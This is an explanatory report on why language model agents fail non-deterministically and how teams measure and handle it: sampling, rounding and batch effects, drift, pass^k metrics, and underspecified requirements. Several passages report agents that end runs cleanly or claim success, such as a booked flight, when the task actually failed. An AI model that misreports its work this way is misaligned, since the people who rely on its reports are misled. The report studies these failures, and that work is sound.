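# Non-deterministic failure in deployed language model agents and how practitioners respond

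## What it means for an agent to fail non-deterministically

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to carry out a task in several steps. It can call tools to query a database, edit a file or run a test, then use the result to choose its next step. An agent can complete a task correctly on one attempt and get it wrong on the next, a problem that software and data teams seldom had with conventional programs. A failure is non-deterministic when it occurs in some attempts but not others, even though nothing the team controls has changed.

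### Agents, harnesses, runs and trajectories

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A second program, the harness (sometimes called the scaffold), gives the model context and tools, sets its permissions and determines when the agent stops. When the model's text includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next piece of text. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

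The harness can cause an agent's failures. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that the cause was three faults in the harness, not the models. Anthropic had meant the harness to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive.

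A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first prompt to final output. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies. Trajectories are long. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes thousands of them, each the equivalent of dozens of pages. The last lines of a trajectory are poor evidence of what happened. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the run has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation.

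The revenue agent is an invented example. Every Monday, it reads a retailer's sales database and reports the previous week's revenue. If the data pipeline (the chain of programs that copies orders from the shop into the database) has broken, the agent also proposes a code change to repair it. The retailer and all figures about it and the agent are also invented.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

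Suppose the retailer's data team restores the database to the same snapshot ten times, gives the agent the same prompt each time, and gets eight correct reports and two wrong ones. This is non-determinism in the strict sense. The snapshot is necessary because the data differ from one Monday to the next, which makes each Monday's report a different task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the opposite quality consistency. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and they set it to zero where a model allowed it, so that the model always took the most probable token. Outcome consistency was still low across all the models.

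People also call an agent unpredictable when nobody can say beforehand which inputs will break it. The revenue agent might handle every week correctly except those in which a customer returns goods bought in an earlier month, and get those weeks wrong every time. Ten runs on the same week would then agree, so repeating runs would not expose the problem. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions and still break when a user rewords the request. The agent's own warning signs vary in usefulness. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and checked whether successes got higher ratings than failures. Recent models had generally improved at this on customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and other assistant work, where some of the newest were worse.

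The third meaning is drift, or behavior that changes over weeks. According to studies reviewed in *Silent Updates* (2026), providers often alter deployed models without telling users. Even a fixed version name does not guarantee fixed behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one pinned model version in June and August and found that it had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary cases.

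Drift is easy to confuse with run-to-run variation, because comparing two dates also means comparing two runs. An agent with an unchanging 80% success rate will score nine or more out of ten in 38% of tests and seven or fewer in 32%, so a fall from nine to seven between March and May may be chance. Measuring drift therefore requires a baseline for run-to-run variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across three months of 2023 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who also repeated questions to the same version and got different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used two runs a day as its baseline. Scores differed more between consecutive days than between the two runs of one day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the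 presidential actions. But the order of the items also changed from day to day and stayed the same within a day, which may explain some of that gap.

### Systematic failures and silent ones

An average score does not distinguish systematic failures, which recur in nearly every run of the same task, from non-deterministic ones. Roig (2025), who read 900 trajectories of agents working on files, spreadsheets and databases for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, observes that a score of 75% does not show whether the other 25% are random or systematic failures. The difference matters because retrying may fix a random failure but will not fix a systematic one, though a systematic failure is easier for an engineer to study because it recurs.

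Benchmarks that repeat each task find both systematic and intermittent failures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, there was one type of task on which 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt. On another type, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of an agent on each of 87 tasks. The agent never passed 63 of them, passed 12 every time, and passed the other 12 only sometimes. Most of its failures were therefore probably systematic, but it was unreliable on half of the tasks it passed at least once. Five runs are too few to be certain, because an agent with a one-in-five chance of success on a task would fail all five runs 33% of the time.

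Failures also differ in whether anyone notices them. A loud failure raises an error, as when the revenue agent's query times out and no report arrives. In a silent failure, the result is wrong or missing but no error appears that a person can act on, as when the report arrives on Monday as usual with refunded orders counted as sales. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

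The best count of silent failures comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. A program then compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended cleanly, with a closing message and no open question to the user. In 67% of the failed runs, the agent had also changed something in the database and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. A supervisor who watched only for error messages at the end would have accepted these two thirds of the failures. The tasks were routine office work and weren't designed to trick the agents, though the share may differ in other kinds of work.

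Both distinctions apply at once. If the revenue agent counts refunds as sales every week, anyone who reconciles one report with the accounts will find the fault. If it does so in one week out of five, the same check will most likely cover a correct report and miss the fault.

### Why reproducing the fault no longer works

To debug an ordinary program, an engineer first reproduces the fault by running the program on the input that caused it. She then changes the code and runs the same input again to check that the failure is gone. Both steps rely on the same input giving the same result.

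If an agent fails in one run out of five, a rerun will probably not reproduce the fault. Three reruns will all succeed 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the engineer may conclude that whoever reported the fault was mistaken. Checking a repair is harder still, because even if the repair did nothing, the agent has an 80% chance of passing the next run. The engineer needs 14 successes in a row before the probability of such a streak at the old failure rate drops below 5%. For a fault that occurs in one run out of twenty, she needs 59.

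Anthropic says that teams without a standing set of tests wait for complaints, reproduce them by hand, fix what they find and cannot tell a real decline from noise. When users reported worse answers from Anthropic's own models in August 2025, the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traced them to three infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the Claude Code complaints of 2026 were confusing because three product changes had each reached a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported quite different symptoms. Anthropic reported that two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. These bugs had definite causes,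 but a customer's team had no way to tell them from chance because it could not see any of the changes.

### Measuring repeated success: pass@k and pass^k

If one run settles little, a team has to count over many. Two measures are standard, and they pull in opposite directions.

The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for programming problems that came with automatic tests, where a program can generate many solutions and keep one that passes. Their model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k for a task, run it n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only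 failures, and

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, needed something stricter, since a customer does not get to pick the best of eight conversations. They introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Its estimate is the share of choices that contain only successes:

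pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For a benchmark, one computes either figure task by task and then averages. When k is 1, both equal the plain success rate.

The revenue agent succeeded in eight of its ten runs on one snapshot, so its pass^1 is 8/10 = 0.80. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs and 56 ways to choose three of the eight successes, so pass^3 is 56/120 = 0.47. By the same calculation, pass^5 is 56/252 = 0.22. The agent's pass@3 is 1 because only two runs failed, so any three runs include a success.

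Raising the success rate to the power k is correct if the true rate is known. Here 80% is only an estimate from ten runs, and this shortcut gives 0.8⁵ = 0.33, while counting gives 0.22. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut is too high on average when the rate is estimated, because a lucky batch raises the result more than an equally unlucky batch lowers it. For a true rate of 80%, the shortcut averages 0.41 over many batches of ten, while the counting formula averages the correct 0.33. Chen and colleagues warn against the corresponding shortcut for pass@k.

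The counting formula is right only on average, though, and a single batch of ten runs is too small to give a reliable estimate for streaks of eight. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes the same eight successes in ten, computes a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would serve eight in a row well 17% of the time.

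### The same average, two different agents

Suppose the revenue agent has many tasks and succeeds in 80% of all runs. If it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^5 is 0.80, the same as its pass^1, and all its failures are systematic. If it instead has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^5 is 0.33 and all its failures are non-deterministic. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. An agent that always fails a task therefore scores 1 on it, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The revenue agent scores 1 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

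Real agents fall in between. The best model in Yao and colleagues' tests completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run but had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have handled some tasks very reliably. Newer agents show similar gaps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for one agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass^3 scores were between a third and a half of their pass@3 scores.

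Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, which gives a more detailed picture. The table sorts the tasks by how often each of four models passed them.

| Model | Average success rate | Passed in all 20 runs | Passed in some runs | Passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
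| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart on average, within measurement error, but GPT-5.4 has twice as many tasks that it passes on some runs and fails on others. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 is even larger. Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, another language model whose replies differ from run to run, though every agent faced the same one. A team using Claude Opus 5 could test for the 106 tasks it never completes and avoid assigning them to it. GPT-5.4 has few such tasks, and 334 that might succeed on a retry, provided that someone can recognize the correct result.

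## Why identical runs give different results

A retry can turn a failure into a success only if something differs between the two runs. Some of the difference is deliberate, since most agents generate text partly at random. The rest comes from variation in the arithmetic on the servers that run the model and in what the agent's tools return.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores from the longer text.

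The temperature setting changes the token probabilities before the model samples from them. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has, at temperature T, a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the revenue agent is writing a query, and its next token determines whether it adds up the column for gross sales or the one for sales net of refunds. If the probabilities are 60% for gross sales and 40% for net sales at temperature 1, they become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the agent always chooses gross sales, which is the wrong column in this example, so the failure is no longer non-deterministic and occurs on every run.

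Runs that use sampling can still give identical results. Software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. The example request in *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the model-serving program vLLM, combines a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed and should return the same text every time. That works only if the probabilities are also the same every time, and on an ordinary server they are not.

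### Rounding

Computers store fractions to a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1000 when it adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because 1004 rounds to 1000 after each addition. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

- (a + b) + c: 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again.
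- a + (b + c): 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a more extreme case in which a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is slightly coarser than the three-digit computer above. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan et al., 2025; published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives an example. In BF16, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

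Errors of this size matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show one model answering the same question twice at temperature zero. At the point where the answers split, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, so the model chose "know". In the other run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose "have".

### Server load and the order of addition

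The operations that a model uses to generate text do not normally depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. Thinking Machines disputes a common explanation, which it quotes from Yuan and colleagues, that the order of addition changes because a GPU adds numbers on many cores at once and the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

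The batch size varies between runs because a server processes several users' requests together, and how many depends on the traffic at that moment. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two processors adding up a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the software splits it to keep both processors busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows, and the same row is computed as ((a + b) + c) + d. A user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although none of their text leaks into the output.

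Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and received 80 distinct texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, but the texts went on to differ in other places.

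The proposed remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The kernels were slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where the standard software took 26 seconds for 1,000 requests, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42.

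Later measurements also found large slowdowns. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests in one batch, though only one needed a repeatable answer. Because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

Both groups propose faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad every batch to the same size, so that the fast kernels always add in the same order. Their system produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels did. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed, recompute short stretches in a fixed order, and discard whatever follows a mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no correction. This method mainly slows the requests that need repeatability.

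### Numerical precision and reasoning models

A team can also reduce the rounding error itself. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers kept the temperature at zero and ran the models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

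On AIME'24, a set of competition math problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, and its answer length had one of about 9,000 tokens. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged somewhere, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Most of the differences in wording must have left the score unchanged or cancelled out.

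In FP32, only 2.2% of those answers diverged. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore stored the model in 16 bits and calculated in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% with a third less memory than full FP32.

Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions. The share of positions with a gap below a given size shrank in proportion to that size, so arithmetic ten times finer gives about ten times fewer flips. They also ran three small models on three types of GPU. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Cloud customers usually can't choose which type handles a request.

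Deterministic modes may not be fully deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave the same scores every time. With Gemma 3 4B, the scores in all four changed with batch size, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. A changed score does not always change the text. Gemma 3 is also not on vLLM's list of validated models.

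### Tools, clocks, networks and data

Tool replies are another source of variation in an agent, because each reply becomes part of the text the model continues from. The revenue agent's main query may time out when the database is busy, and the agent may then use last night's summary table instead. New orders may also arrive between two runs without the team noticing.

Even the date can change a model's output. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's standard prompt format includes the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone made outputs diverge for up to 37.6% of the prompts. The researchers could easily have attributed this to the hardware. They fixed the date for all the results they report.

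Memory and processor limits also affect success. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Between the strictest limit and no limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. In one task, some models began by installing a large collection of data science packages, and under a tight limit the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution.

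Anthropic set those limits on purpose, so the 6 points do not measure run-to-run variation. However, a brief spike in memory use can kill one run but not the next. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring the effect, that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic.

*WatchPoint* (2026) suggests how large the combined effect can be. It compares two runs of a coding model on 980 web development tasks, with the temperature at zero and identical conditions for the first attempt. On 113 tasks (11.5%), the model passed in one run and failed in the other. A second model's results differed on 12.7% of 820 tasks. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from rounding and how much from changes in the environment.

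### How a small difference grows

One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model computes each new token from all the earlier ones. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a small model one at a time, then sent them again alongside other traffic, generating 512 tokens per response. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, however, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

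Identical runs are more likely to diverge when the output is longer. If each token has probability p of flipping, the probability of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With a flip rate of one in 10,000, that is 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often whole answers would differ, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate.

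In a chatbot's answer, the split may only replace a word with a synonym, but an agent may issue a different command, get a different reply and continue from there. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied how much this changes agents' results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent must resolve a reported issue in a real open-source project, and automated tests check its work. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (the recommended one and zero) into 12 set-ups, and ran each set-up ten times on every task. This produced 60,000 trajectories with about 31 tool calls each.

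A benchmark score usually comes from one run of each task. Across the 12 set-ups, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. If a developer changes a prompt and the score rises by two points in a single run, the gain may be due to chance.

The trajectories split very early. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature. At temperature zero, they stayed identical until the 56th. Lowering the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread in scores, and it cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both temperatures. Zero is therefore not a safe default for an agent, and a team considering it would need to measure its effect on success first.

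Bjarnason and colleagues chose one pair of runs to illustrate how a split can play out. Both agents were asked to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework, at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent then searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and succeeded. This example does not prove that the wording decided the outcome, since either run could still have gone differently after the 94th token.

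The gap between pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, and pass^k, the share solved in all k, shows how often runs of the same task give mixed results. DeepSWE-preview in the other harness, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five runs would include both successes and failures on 37% of tasks, on average. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 under 1%, so much of its record reflects consistent success or failure on particular tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger model, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures, which leaves 27% of tasks with mixed results.

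### Do stronger models vary less?

All three models in that study are open-weight and weaker than today's best. Newer results suggest that the variation depends largely on how hard the tasks are for the model.

A strong model can be very consistent on familiar tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It completed 42 of them every time, two of them four times and six never. The same model is much less consistent on harder tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven recent models five times on each of 100 programming tasks selected for difficulty. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 tasks at least once but only 15 every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 at least once but only 9 every time. The gap was similar for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in 2026. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning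 and optimization problems, it solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs and 14 every time.

A stable average can hide variation between runs. Of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score, but its results on individual tasks varied the most, because good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out. A steady overall score is therefore of little use to a team that needs one particular task done.

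### Do errors compound?

If each step has a 99% chance of being right and a single wrong step ruins the run, a 50-step run has a 61% chance of success and a 160-step run has a 20% chance. Under these assumptions, very long runs would almost always fail.

Real agents do not follow this curve. In tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, yet they earned similar shares of the available credit (64% and 67%). Within each model, the number of steps in a run had almost no correlation with the run's score (between −0.15 and +0.17).

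The calculation is wrong because it assumes every error is final. A coding agent that breaks a program will often run the tests, read the error message and fix the program. Suppose that 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs a share r of those errors. If we ignore the extra steps that repairs take, a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^50. This is 78% if the agent repairs half of its errors and 95% if it repairs 90% of them.

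Extra steps may be a good sign, because some of them are checks. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at different settings for how much it reasons. From the lowest setting to the highest, the average run grew from 31 actions to 54, and the share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%.

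None of this gives a value for r. Tasks differ in length and difficulty, and Vrdoljak and colleagues left out runs that hit the limit on steps or output, some of which may have been stuck in failed repairs. An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. When the revenue agent adds up the wrong column, it gets no error message, and every later step uses the wrong total. For errors like this, r is close to zero and the pessimistic calculation is roughly right.

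### What deterministic inference would fix

Deterministic inference means that the same model, prompt and seed always produce the same text, whatever else the server is doing. Its main benefit is that engineers can replay a failure. An engineer who had the prompt, the seed and a recording of the tool replies could reproduce the revenue agent's Monday failure exactly, change one thing and see whether the fault disappeared. She would no longer need 14 clean runs to rule out luck on that input. Cooper and colleagues add that banks, hospitals and law firms may have to reproduce a model's exact response for an audit.

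Few teams can replay a run exactly today. Gond and colleagues observe that deterministic inference is used mostly for debugging and verification, and suggest that this may be because it is slower. A team that rents its model can use deterministic inference only if the provider offers it, and a replay would no longer match the original run once the provider updated the model.

Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. If the revenue agent succeeds with 80% of seeds on a given week's data, a fixed seed has a 20% chance of producing a wrong report for that week. Retrying with the same seed and the same tool replies would produce the same wrong report.

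The agent would also remain sensitive to wording. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes that preserve meaning, such as changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples, substantially shifted models' performance. Adding a comma to the prompt creates a new input, as does each Monday's new set of orders, and getting repeatable results on an old input doesn't show how the agent will handle a new one.

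## Deciding and stating what the agent should do

Even if an agent gave the same answer every time, someone would still have to decide which answer is right. The revenue agent has to report last week's revenue, but its prompt doesn't specify whether to deduct refunds. It also doesn't specify whether the week ends at midnight in Chicago, where the retailer keeps its books, or at midnight UTC, the international standard time the database uses to record orders. Midnight UTC is early evening in Chicago, so the choice determines which week includes a few hours of Sunday sales.

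The retailer left these questions open unintentionally. The finance team has always deducted refunds and sees no need to mention it. The time zone has never come up because the old report came from a program written years ago, with the answers to both questions built in. The agent writes a new query on every run, so it has to answer them again each time.

Suppose the agent deducts refunds in 90% of runs and uses Chicago time in 90% of runs, and that the two choices are independent. One week's data can then produce four different reports:

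| Refunds | End of week | Reported revenue | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducted | Chicago | $381,000 | 81% |
| Deducted | UTC | $374,000 | 9% |
| Not deducted | Chicago | $412,000 | 9% |
| Not deducted | UTC | $405,000 | 1% |

The finance team wants the first. If the agent made each of these two open choices correctly 90% of the time, about 80% of its reports would be correct, even if it never made a mistake in its code. With ten such choices, only 35% would be correct.

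### What models do with unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this problem underspecification, in which a prompt omits essential requirements and so leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviors possible. They drew up 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Some came from real prompts. A model suggested the others, and human annotators picked out the important ones. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the other ten, so the researchers could compare how often outputs met a requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. Short programs and LLM judges (language models that grade another model's output) checked the outputs, and the judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

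Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather on the travel dates. Many of the revenue agent's difficult cases are conditional too, such as a refund on an order from an earlier month or a week in which the clocks change.

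An agent that guesses an unstated requirement correctly may also stop doing so when its model changes. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When the version changed, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Compliance with unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as compliance with stated ones. These results don't measure variation across repeated runs of a single prompt, so they support the arithmetic for the revenue agent only indirectly.

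### Why not state everything?

Yang and colleagues also tested longer prompts as a remedy. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. If misses were independent, 78% of outputs would meet all 19 requirements at a rate of 98.7% per requirement, but only 5% would at 85.0%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models missed others for no obvious reason. For instance, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. An automatic search for the requirements worth stating raised Llama's average by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter, partly by dropping instructions that the model followed by default.

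The models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the requirements concerned the content and style of prose. Newer evidence on software suggests the opposite. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. Two smaller current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 6% and 5% of the jobs when given only the client's first request, and 75% and 71% when given the complete requirements from the start.

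Part of that jump comes from the test design, because the acceptance tests expect particular inputs and outputs that no developer could guess from an incomplete request. Still, the full requirements clearly did far more good than harm. Each job had only about five tested requirements, and they determined whether the software worked at all. It therefore makes sense to state whatever decides whether a result is acceptable and leave out preferences that the model already follows. The team should still test for those preferences, since the next model may not follow them.

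### Criteria drift

All this assumes that the team knows its requirements. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often discover them only by looking at outputs. The researchers asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad while a tool proposed checks and kept those that best matched their marks. Their standards changed as they worked, which the researchers named criteria drift.

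Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Participants had to grade outputs to find the criteria they needed for grading. One who had started with the criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

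The sessions were short, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because they depended on the outputs people happened to see, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a grading rubric as they read more of the class's work.

Adding a criterion is quite different from relaxing one, though. If the finance manager objects to a report because it counts gift cards as sales, she has discovered a requirement. If she decides that an error of 2% is acceptable because the agent is usually off by about that much, she may just have got used to its errors. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how much of this is real drift and how much is a reaction to the particular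 outputs they saw. A partial safeguard is to ask a colleague who has not seen the outputs whether the new standard makes sense.

Later work has followed people's judgments over longer periods. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated conversations with a language model, then rated 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later. Their trust in the answers had fallen, in part because some had since acted on the advice and seen how it turned out. But trust was the only rating that changed significantly, and only barely (p = .045). *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that the apparent gains from tuning a system to one round of human ratings might vanish after accounting for changes in the raters' standards.

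Reading outputs may not produce a complete set of rules either. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for automatic scoring, argues that people must also compare outputs across score levels to learn which criteria separate good from bad. It also argues that the resulting rules must cover every input. For the revenue agent, that means comparing correct reports with wrong ones, as well as collecting complaints about the wrong ones.

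### Three gulfs between people, instructions and data

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider problem as three gulfs. DocWrangler is a workspace for building pipelines in which a language model processes data, for instance by extracting symptoms from transcripts of medical appointments and then summarizing them.

The gulf of comprehension lies between people and their data. People have too many documents to read, so they don't know what the data contain. An analyst at the retailer may not know that the orders table includes test orders from the web team.

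The gulf of specification is the gap between people and their instructions. People first have to work out what they want and then put it into words. An analyst who types "revenue" but means revenue after refunds has not fully stated what they want.

The gulf of generalization lies between the instructions and the data, because a model can misapply even a clear prompt. Even if the prompt includes a rule to deduct refunds, the revenue agent might miss partial refunds in a separate table. Rewording the rule would not help much, so the team would do better to split the task into smaller steps.

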